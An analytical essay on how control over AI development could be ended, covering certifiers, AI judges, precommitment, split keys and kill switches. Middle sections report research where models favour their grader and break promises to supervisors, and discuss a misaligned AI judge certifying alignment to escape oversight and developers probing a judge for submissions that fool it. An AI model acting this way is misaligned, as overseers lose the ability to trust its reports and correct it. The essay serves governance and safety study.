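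Both drafts specify more carefully how an attack ends than how the treaty ends. A country may use force as a last resort to stop somebody from building superintelligence, but it must publicly state the conditions under which it will end the attack. It must stop when the treaty's authorities certify that the dangerous activity is over, when it has verified that the hardware is gone, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed. The drafts could have included similar conditions, with a named certifier, for ending the halt as a whole.

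### Making control end unless somebody renews it

For emergencies after terrorist attacks, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed almost the opposite of the reverse veto. The American president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then extend the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority, but the next two months would require 60 per cent, the following two 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. If support stayed at 65 per cent throughout, the emergency would end within about five months. Opposition politicians would also hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency.

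This rule suits a monopoly on AI, because the steward would have to persuade more people the longer it stayed. It looks far more dangerous for a halt. On a 15-member council, an 80 per cent rule would require 12 votes to continue the halt, so four governments that wanted to race could end it for everyone.

American judges who found unconstitutional conditions in prisons sometimes supervised those prisons for decades. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 limits this supervision through deadlines and a duty to give reasons. Officials can ask a court to end a supervision order two years after the judge made it, and again a year after each refusal. The judge must end the order unless she finds in writing that it is still necessary to correct an ongoing violation of federal rights and goes no further than necessary. If she hasn't ruled within 30 days, or 90 if she has good cause for delay,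 the order is suspended until she does. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension rule in 2000.

An AI treaty could likewise require the steward to show every year that the original danger still exists, and suspend some of the steward's powers if the certifier took too long. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has a weaker deadline for medium-sized training runs. The developer may go ahead if its agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes, subject only to an appeal.

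Such a default could also hurt the prisoners whom the orders under the prison law protected. They had little political power and could lose that protection if a judge was slow. Under an AI halt, the companies asking for release would have excellent lawyers and could file thousands of pages of evidence a week before the deadline. A halt should therefore continue while the certifier is working, so that delay doesn't endanger the public, and the agency should face a penalty for delay.

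The Iran deal combined outside certification with fixed dates. Several restrictions would end after a set number of years or when the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first. The limits on missile technology, for example, would end by October 2023 at the latest. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, so the fixed dates applied. According to Security Council Report (2025), the last step was a "termination day", 18 October 2025, when the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

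Ending control at certification or on a fixed date, whichever is earlier, is a good rule for a monopoly because control can end early if it succeeds early and can't continue past the date. The rule doesn't protect against ending too soon, since the date arrives whether or not the danger has gone. For a halt, "whichever is later" would be safer, but the date would then no longer limit how long a biased certifier could prolong the halt.

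The negotiators did include a way to restore the old sanctions. If a country in the deal told the Council it believed another was seriously breaking its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This "snapback" turned the reverse veto round, so that no permanent member could protect Iran by blocking a vote. France, Germany and Britain used it in August 2025, less than two months before their power to do so would have expired. In the September vote, four members supported continued relief, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to a United Nations record. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before termination day.

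The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran as a mechanism that nobody could block, but governments could still deny that it had happened. The clause required only that a country *believe* there was a serious breach, which is almost impossible to disprove, so Russia attacked the procedure instead. Its ambassador said the three European countries had not followed the deal's process for settling disputes (UN News, 2025). The argument was still going on in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. UN staff had put the sanctions list back on the website, and Russia called their position unlawful. The United States complained that two members were blocking the sanctions committee's regular report. Even when a default takes effect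 automatically, somebody must announce that it has, and the Council's members had not agreed whom to believe.

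## AI systems as certifiers

Governments that can't agree on which people to believe might agree to rely on an AI system instead. It could play one of three roles. As an evidence-gatherer, it would search and sort the material, and human certifiers would make the finding. As an adviser, it would propose a finding that the human certifiers could accept or reject. As a judge, it would make the finding itself, and the steward's powers would end without anyone else having to act.

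Nuclear inspectors already use AI to gather evidence. Euratom's inspectors, who check civil nuclear material in the EU, are introducing a tool for training AI models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says the tool leaves humans in full control. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) applies AI models to surveillance footage because the IAEA is struggling with the growing volume of images.

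An AI system meant only to advise is in practice a judge if the people it advises accept all its findings because they have no time to check them.

### What an AI certifier could do better

An AI certifier could read every training log and test transcript a developer produced, while a panel of fifteen experts could read only a sample.

People could also test an AI certifier on past cases. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests running AI auditors on internal documents that came out after old scandals, such as Enron's emails, and running AI arbitrators alongside real arbitrations to compare the results. Testers could give an AI 500 practice cases, which would be impractical with a human panel. But a model's training data may include accounts of Enron, so testers would need cases whose outcomes aren't in that data.

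Every party could have its own copy of the judge, run it on the same evidence and look for bias. But developers could also use their copies to search privately for submissions that fool the judge. If one submission in 1,000 would fool it, a developer that tried 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

For rivals, the biggest attraction may be that an AI system can examine secrets without passing them on, whereas a human inspector remembers what she has seen. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as the go-between. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. They agree on a model, a prompt and the only permitted answers, YES and NO. The model reads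 the code and the database, answers, and keeps no memory of what it read. A treaty body could use the same method to check whether any training run had exceeded the limit.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system of this kind. The model runs in a sealed part of the hardware that the computer's other software can't read. The system computes a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the input and the output, and signs it with a protected key. Anyone who has the agreed model's fingerprint can then confirm that the answer came from that model and not an altered version. They tested the system on fairly small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

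The signature shows which model read which files, but not whether the files were genuine, so a developer could supply invented training logs and still get a properly signed answer. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He's examples are Intel and Nvidia, which China might not accept because both are American. Even one-word answers reveal a lot if an inspector can keep asking questions, since twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from about a million (2^20).

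According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified centre to run private checks. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that such hardware can't reveal what happens in data centres that don't have it, including secret ones.

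Better analysis may not settle the argument either. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks (August 2026) that improved AI detects more violations but also infers more secrets from the same data. If governments limit the data to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more assurance.

### AI arbitrators in commercial disputes

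Companies often take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and since November 2025 some have been able to choose an AI arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes this optional tool, which handles construction disputes between two parties that need no hearing. The parties first check that the tool has understood their submissions. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and authorises, so the tool acts as an adviser rather than an arbitrator.

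Construction disputes are a sensible place to start because people have already decided so many of them. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the Association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards. A tool for certifying that alignment has been solved would have no comparable examples to train on, because nobody has made that finding before.

There is still little evidence that the tool is fair. Aceris Law objects that the assurances rest largely on confidence in the institution rather than independent scrutiny. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Forethought is enthusiastic about AI arbitrators but thinks the full version would need more fairness and neutrality than anyone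 can achieve today.

### The circularity objection

Asking an AI judge whether alignment is solved raises a problem that construction disputes don't:

1. People can rely on the judge's finding only if the judge is aligned.
2. Whether people can reliably build aligned AI is part of what they are asking it.
3. So people who don't already know the answer can't rely on the finding, and people who do know don't need it.

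Shumailov and colleagues don't escape this, because their scheme assumes a trustworthy model that is aligned with the parties' expectations.

The conclusion is a little too strong, since an unreliable judge can still provide some evidence. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a method of alignment works, and she asks a judge trained with that method whether it does. If the method works, the judge is aligned and answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that the judge is misaligned and always says YES. Otherwise, it still answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. A YES raises her confidence only to 64 per cent, but a NO lowers it to about 10 per cent.

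On these assumptions, she should give the judge's refusal much more weight than its approval. But this depends on her guess that a misaligned judge would approve. If a misaligned judge preferred to keep a halt in place, she should distrust a NO instead.

She could first try to test the judge's alignment, but a model can behave well because somebody is grading it.

### Models that side with their grader

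In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on roughly 9,000 invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader liked, the model was following the grader.

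The researchers first tried this on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

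Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Stage of training | After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | After learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so they hadn't taught it to lie. But anyone who tested it only when it expected a reward for honesty would have concluded that it was very honest. The late model was also affected much more than the early one in a second experiment, in which the models could falsify reports to regulators.

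This was a single training run of an older model, and most of the tasks were short, so the results don't show that today's released models would make dishonest certifiers. But the same tendency grew in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

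Certifiers could use the method to test an AI judge. They would teach one copy that its grader rewards judging the condition met, teach another that its grader rewards judging it unmet, and give both the same evidence. If the copies reached different findings, certifiers shouldn't use the judge. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the documents used to teach the copies may not have affected them enough. Højmark and colleagues also warn that future models may recognise implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences.

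### Ways out of the circle

Certifiers could use a weaker judge that people understand better, such as a model studied for years. The o3 results give this some support, since information about the grader changed the early model's rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. But a weaker judge may miss what a stronger model hides, as monitors missed many of the escapes in AISI's tests.

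A weak judge can also look more careful than it is. Shumailov and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, check whether colourings of small networks followed a simple rule. It seemed cautious, because it approved only 14 per cent of the correct colourings and 83 per cent of its approvals were right. But its overall accuracy was 35 per cent, which implies that about 73 per cent of all the colourings were correct. Its approval therefore raised the chance that a colouring was correct only from about 73 to 83 per cent, and a judge that approved everything would have been correct about twice as often overall.

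Using judges from several developers should reduce some biases. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own writing above writing by people and other models. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Duddu and He guarded against this sort of bias by using a leak-checking model from a different company than the models it supervises.

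But different developers' models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Also in 2025, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Five AI judges may therefore share a weakness, which is what made extra votes nearly worthless in the example of five certifiers.

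Certifiers wouldn't have to trust the judge if they could check its work by simpler means. An AI system might find a mathematical proof that no person could find, and a small, well-tested program could check every step. As with proofs that an AI system is safe, this works only for claims that people can state exactly, such as that a piece of software never lets a model change its monitor's settings. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at writing a program to check the colourings than at checking them itself.

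No one can yet verify the claim that alignment is solved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where treaty inspectors could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. Methods for studying a model's inner workings don't yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

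The most practical solution is to avoid using AI judges to assess alignment. They could still determine whether any data centre had exceeded a limit, or whether a steward's published results matched its records. People could recheck a random sample of the answers. A sample without mistakes would put an upper limit on the error rate, as a test record without failures does.

Random checks are much worse at catching a rare, deliberate lie. If a judge made 100,000 findings and lied in only one, a random sample of 300 would miss the lie 99.7 per cent of the time. People should therefore always check the findings that ending control depends on. They should also look at some of the evidence the AI system left out, because a system that gathers evidence can steer a human panel by choosing what the panel reads.

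### Conflicts of interest in both directions

A steward that trains the judge is in effect its grader, so a judge like the late o3 model might find whatever it expected the steward to reward. The steward could bias the judge without asking for a false finding, by rewarding it for noticing every gap in the evidence and never for recognising that the evidence was good enough.

The parties could prevent this by agreeing on the judge before anyone knows who will gain from its findings, and by publishing its fingerprint so nobody can secretly replace it. But they would have to update the judge as AI changed, and each update would give the steward another chance to influence it.

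Rival governments could also each bring their own AI judge. Uppsala University (2026) found that in 95 per cent of the two-party arms treaties it studied, the states inspected each other. About 47 per cent of treaties with more parties used inspectors from an institution, whose findings are harder to dismiss as political. Two AI judges might disagree along the same lines as their governments, but if both found the condition met, even the judge trained by the more reluctant side would have approved.

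If an AI system judges whether alignment is solved, a positive finding might free AI systems from human oversight, including the judge, its copies or its successors. An aligned judge would ignore this, but a misaligned one might have a strong reason to find that alignment is solved. Human certifiers can have money or careers at stake, but their freedom doesn't depend on the finding. The parties could keep the judge under oversight whatever it found, though that wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if it cared about other AI systems.

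These two biases won't necessarily cancel out. A company with a monopoly might want its judge to be strict about ending the monopoly but lenient about releasing its AI agents from outside oversight, because both would make it money. The company and a misaligned judge would then both want the agents released.

### Whether a correct finding binds people

An AI judge might be aligned and correctly find that control can end, but give an argument too long and difficult for anyone to follow. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, people would seem bound to accept the judge's finding, much as patients have good reason to follow a competent doctor. But they would first need grounds to believe that the judge was competent and honest, which raises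 the circularity objection again.

Another philosopher, David Estlund, argues that being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. A Quebec court reasoned similarly in April 2026, in what Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported case of its kind. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in a human arbitrator's award. According to Gowling WLG, the court agreed that the contract's disputed 90-day notice period was valid, and it said that an arbitrator's legal error was no reason to annul an award. It annulled this one because the arbitrator had handed over part of his decision to AI.

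The court asked whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties chose (Arbitration Matters, *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*). It didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI, and parties who had knowingly chosen an AI arbitrator would probably have had a much weaker complaint. The court also stressed that written reasons help people trust a decision (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

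Most beneficiaries of an AI treaty won't have chosen the AI certifier, and they can't opt out of its finding the way a construction company can opt out of AI arbitration. Governments could consent for them, but that consent is a weak justification for imposing an irreversible decision that nobody understands. It better justifies a small step, such as slightly raising the limit on training runs, if people can watch the results and restore the old limit.

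For irreversible steps, human certifiers should be free to refuse to accept an AI judge's finding if they can't follow its argument. If the judge is right, their refusal will prolong control needlessly. But they could ask the judge for a simpler argument, or for one divided into parts that different experts could check.

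## Binding the steward in advance

Even if everyone accepts a finding that control should end, the steward still has to give up control, and by then it may be too strong for anyone to force it. Precommitment is an attempt to settle the matter earlier, while the steward still needs other people's cooperation. The steward takes a step that will make keeping control later either impossible or subject to a penalty.

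### Why a sincere promise may fail

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve. The kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, and may mean it, but both know that once free, the victim will have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful on the spot, so that the kidnapper can expose it if the victim goes to the police.

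A steward has the same problem when it asks rivals to stop building AI and offers to give up its powers afterwards, because it will have what it wanted before it has to give them up.

Kings who borrowed money were in this position too. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) write that a ruler can make a promise believable by building a reputation for keeping his word or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking it. Reputation works while the king wants to borrow again. It tends to fail in a major war, when he may lose his throne and cares little about future loans. It can also fail when he finds another lender. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

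Suppose a steward would make a one-time gain of 100 by breaking its promise but would lose cooperation worth 10 a year, starting next year. If it values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, the lost cooperation is worth 190 (10 × 0.95 / 0.05), so it keeps the promise. If a crisis makes it value each year at only half the one before, the lost cooperation is worth 10, so it breaks the promise. Even a patient steward will break it once AI can do most of what its partners used to do, because if their help is worth only 1 a year, the lost cooperation is worth only 19.

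Advanced AI could bring both changes at once. A steward might fear a rival's superintelligence as kings feared invasion, while needing foreign engineers less every year. Its leaders could be sincere when they sign and still be wrong about what they will do.

England partly solved this problem after the revolution of 1688, when the Crown began to need Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Under James I, the Crown had borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed more than £20,000 of it at the end of 1609. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing grew more than tenfold, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government. They argue that such an arrangement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reasons to keep the bargain after making it.

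The political scientist David Stasavage finds their argument compelling but incomplete, and argues in *Credible Commitment* that giving more people a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a government's promises credible. An AI treaty also faces a more basic obstacle, because Parliament represented people whose wealth the king needed, while the beneficiaries of an AI monopoly may have nothing the steward needs unless the founding terms leave them in control of something.

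### Who ties whom to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas until the ship is past. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain self-binding, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly.

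Elster later came to doubt that constitutions work this way. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics only try to tie other people's hands. Elster thinks Seip exaggerated, but he now finds the remark more accurate than the idea that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by stopping his rowers' ears with wax.

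MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project fits Seip's remark well. Its kill switches and encrypted weights are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, so the other founders have the most reason to want them. This may be an advantage, because people usually design stronger constraints for others than for themselves. But a steward that writes its own ending clause without other parties involved has little reason to make it binding.

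The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to treating constitutions as self-binding, and Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out two of his arguments. First, Ulysses knows that his judgement will be worse near the Sirens, but a community that changes its mind may just disagree with its predecessors in good faith, and nobody is entitled to call the earlier view its real one. Second, Ulysses' crew carry out an exact order, while judges who apply an abstract principle have to use their own judgement, so the people they restrain are no longer bound simply by their own instructions.

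Both arguments apply to AI. People who draft an ending clause in 2027 will know much less about AI than those who live under it in 2040, and "end control when alignment is solved" takes judgment to apply, unlike Ulysses's order to leave the ropes alone. Waldron thinks a community can deal with brief panics by delaying its decisions while still leaving them to the majority.

Kis replies that even calm, public-spirited people can have a good reason to bind themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. They don't have to think themselves wiser than their successors to do so. This is a further reason to decide at the start of an AI treaty who the certifier will be, and to leave the technical tests for later. Waldron's objection is also weaker when the bound party is a steward, because taking away its power to overrule its beneficiaries gives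 them more control over their own affairs.

In his essay *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) says he asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is easy in the story because everyone knows what the Sirens do. But a steward that begs to keep control might say it has just discovered a new danger, and it might be right.

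### Six devices

| Device | What triggers it | Who can undo it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published pledge | The steward's own finding | The steward, by publishing a new version | The steward accepts the embarrassment |
| Contract with a penalty | A breach that a court or arbitrator recognises | The parties together | The steward pays, or nobody can collect |
| Irrevocable legal structure | An event named in the founding document | Nominally nobody; in practice lawmakers, or regulators who approve a restructuring | The steward moves the assets or changes the law |
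| Split keys and kill switches | Keyholders who refuse to decrypt, or who switch off the computers | Enough keyholders acting together | Somebody copies the decrypted weights, or every keyholder gains from delay |
| Permission that expires | A date that passes without renewal | Whoever can renew it | Renewal becomes routine, or the steward carries on without permission |
| AI systems that refuse to serve | A certifier's finding, or the systems' own judgement | Whoever can retrain or replace them | The steward retrains them, or they misjudge the situation |

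A penalty for keeping control too long works only if it is larger than the gain from doing so. A company could deposit $50 billion with an outside trustee, to be forfeited if it overstayed, but if its monopoly earned $100 billion a year, it would give up the deposit and keep control. The penalty would also give whoever collected it a reason to allege a breach.

A permission can expire physically as well as legally if the steward's chips need a new digital licence to keep working. The steward then can't simply ignore the expiry date, although with enough time it might remove the licence check or make chips without one.

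OpenAI's profit cap shows how a legal limit can be removed. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. That October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan, OpenAI switched to ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of them. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

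OpenAI's cap on investor returns would apply only once profits were enormous, so investors lost nothing from it in the early years. By the time those profits seemed possible, OpenAI needed far more money from investors who didn't want one.

### Pledges that companies revised

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise similar to a steward's promise to step aside. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to later agreements and didn't name anyone else to judge a rival's values or its chances.

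Altman's new set of principles for OpenAI, *Our principles* (2026), omits this promise, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) pointed out. He doesn't explain the omission, but says in general that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions as it learns because the future is very unpredictable. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't commit it to stop competing with anyone. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so outsiders can't be sure whether the promise stands.

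Anthropic made a more detailed promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter safeguards for each higher level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The levels proved hard to recognise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

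Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was this ambiguity, which also affected assessments of biological weapons risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies finished, stronger models were available. The second reason was a political climate opposed to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report described the highest of its security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

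Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

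Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy but speaks for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, rejects the idea that the company should bind itself in advance to rigid commitments. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, though he accepts that the company is responsible for people thinking otherwise. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if its drafters predicted the future well. Otherwise it obstructs good decisions, and employees may follow its letter instead of its purpose. He also reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He thinks that meeting the security standard people associated with those thresholds would have required something like a pause, potentially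 for years.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless.

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting many busy teams to make the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He doesn't think this would have happened without something like that policy. GovAI notes that the company didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. The pledge apparently worked while Anthropic could keep it without giving up too much, but the company withdrew the part that might have stopped it from competing before that part applied. OpenAI also removed its profit cap before it applied, and dropped the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft a few months before its president said AGI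 had arrived. Karnofsky may be right that the old policy had design flaws, though people tend to look hardest for flaws in a promise when they will soon have to keep it.

Anthropic replaced the pause with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their safety or wait until it can. This sensibly addresses the problem of pausing alone, but if every developer waited for strong evidence about the others, perhaps none would act. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and can amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the trustees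 of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 is the policy's ninth version in less than three years.

A monopolist couldn't use competition as an excuse so easily, since the point of a monopoly is to keep competitors out. But it could still point to countries outside the coalition, and nobody could easily check how close they were to catching up.

### Splitting the key

A stronger measure prevents the steward from acting alone. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a secret among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can recover it but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

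Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. We can draw a line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 7. A person with only one point can draw a line through it to any height at x = 0, so she can't rule out any secret. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders to make this exactly true. The same method can require three people by using a parabola, which takes three points to determine, or six people by using a curve that takes six.

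In MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. He suggests nine founding members, so six would have to agree. In practice, they would probably encrypt the weights with one key and split the key, which is much smaller than the weights.

The United States could not then decrypt a stored model alone, or even with four allies. But if all nine founders profited from the monopoly, they could go on decrypting the weights for as long as they liked, because decryption requires only enough shares, whether or not the treaty's purpose has been achieved. If a successor needed the decrypted weights, any four founders could also block the handover by withholding their shares.

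One remedy is to give shares to outsiders. Suppose six representatives of countries outside the project also held one share each, and decryption required 12 of the 15 shares. The nine founders would need at least three outsiders, so any four outsiders could block decryption by refusing together. If the project had to decrypt its models afresh every month, that refusal would soon stop it from using them. The drawback is that any four of the 15 holders could also block decryption for a bad reason, such as to extract money.

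Split keys also protect stored weights better than running ones. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Anyone who copied the weights from a running machine would no longer need the key. A steward with enough chips could also train a new model and keep the whole key.

Kill switches cover some of these gaps, because they stop the data centres, whatever is running there. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to them, but doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, and each of the nine leaders had a 2 per cent chance of doing so needlessly in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year (1 − 0.98^9). Requiring several leaders to agree would make mistakes rarer but would bring back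 the problem of founders who all want to stay. A government could also seize the data centres on its territory and disconnect the switches.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* also proposes a central body that controls the most advanced AI, with states holding collective off-switches, partly to protect against tyranny by that body. This arrangement helps with an ending clause only if some of those states would be better off once control ended.

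### AI systems that enforce the ending

A steward that relied on AI for its administration, police and armed forces could not keep control for long if those systems refused to work for it. Its founders could therefore instruct the systems to stop serving the steward once a certifier found that the condition had been met.

Such an instruction could last a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could keep an institution's goals in force indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) retells the argument for a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It would:

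1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from building systems that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept its goals.

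Forethought compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, but each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. This verification would require much better methods for reading a model's inner workings than anyone has today.

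Using AI to enforce the end of control works better when the condition is that alignment has been solved than it does for most other conditions. If alignment is solved, people can build systems that reliably carry out the handover. If it isn't, the systems may not obey, but control shouldn't end yet. This doesn't help if a misaligned system takes over under cover of enforcing the treaty, or if the steward secretly trains some systems without the instruction to carry out the handover.

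Waldron's objection is strongest here. Judges can reinterpret a badly worded constitution, and later generations can amend or ignore it. An AGI that enforced the original meaning would also enforce any drafting error. If the clause used Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment, which nobody can meet during a halt, the AGI would enforce the halt forever. A steward could also use the four steps to entrench its own rule.

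Forethought notes that such treaties need not be indefinite. The founders could limit the AI enforcers to ensuring that the handover takes place, and require them to accept amendments people make by an agreed procedure. The enforcers should lose their own powers soon after the steward does, or they would become its successor.

### Acting on a false finding

A device that the steward can't stop will end control even if the certifier's finding is wrong. An override would let an honest steward prevent a disaster, but it would also let a dishonest one keep control.

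Suppose the certifier has found that the condition is met, and such findings are right nine times in ten. As before, L is the loss from ending control too early. Let K be the loss from a steward that never leaves, and d the chance that this steward is one. An unstoppable device has an expected loss of 0.1 × L. If the steward can override the device, and an honest steward would do so only when the finding is false, the expected loss is d × K. The unstoppable device is therefore better when d is greater than 0.1 × L / K.

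If permanent rule by the steward would be as bad as a premature ending, the founders should choose the unstoppable device whenever they see more than a 10 per cent chance that the steward would never leave. If a premature ending would be ten times as bad as permanent rule, they should never choose it. With a certifier that was right 99 times in 100, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Better certification therefore makes it safer to bind the steward tightly. The calculation overstates the value of the override, because even an honest steward could mistake a true finding for a false one.

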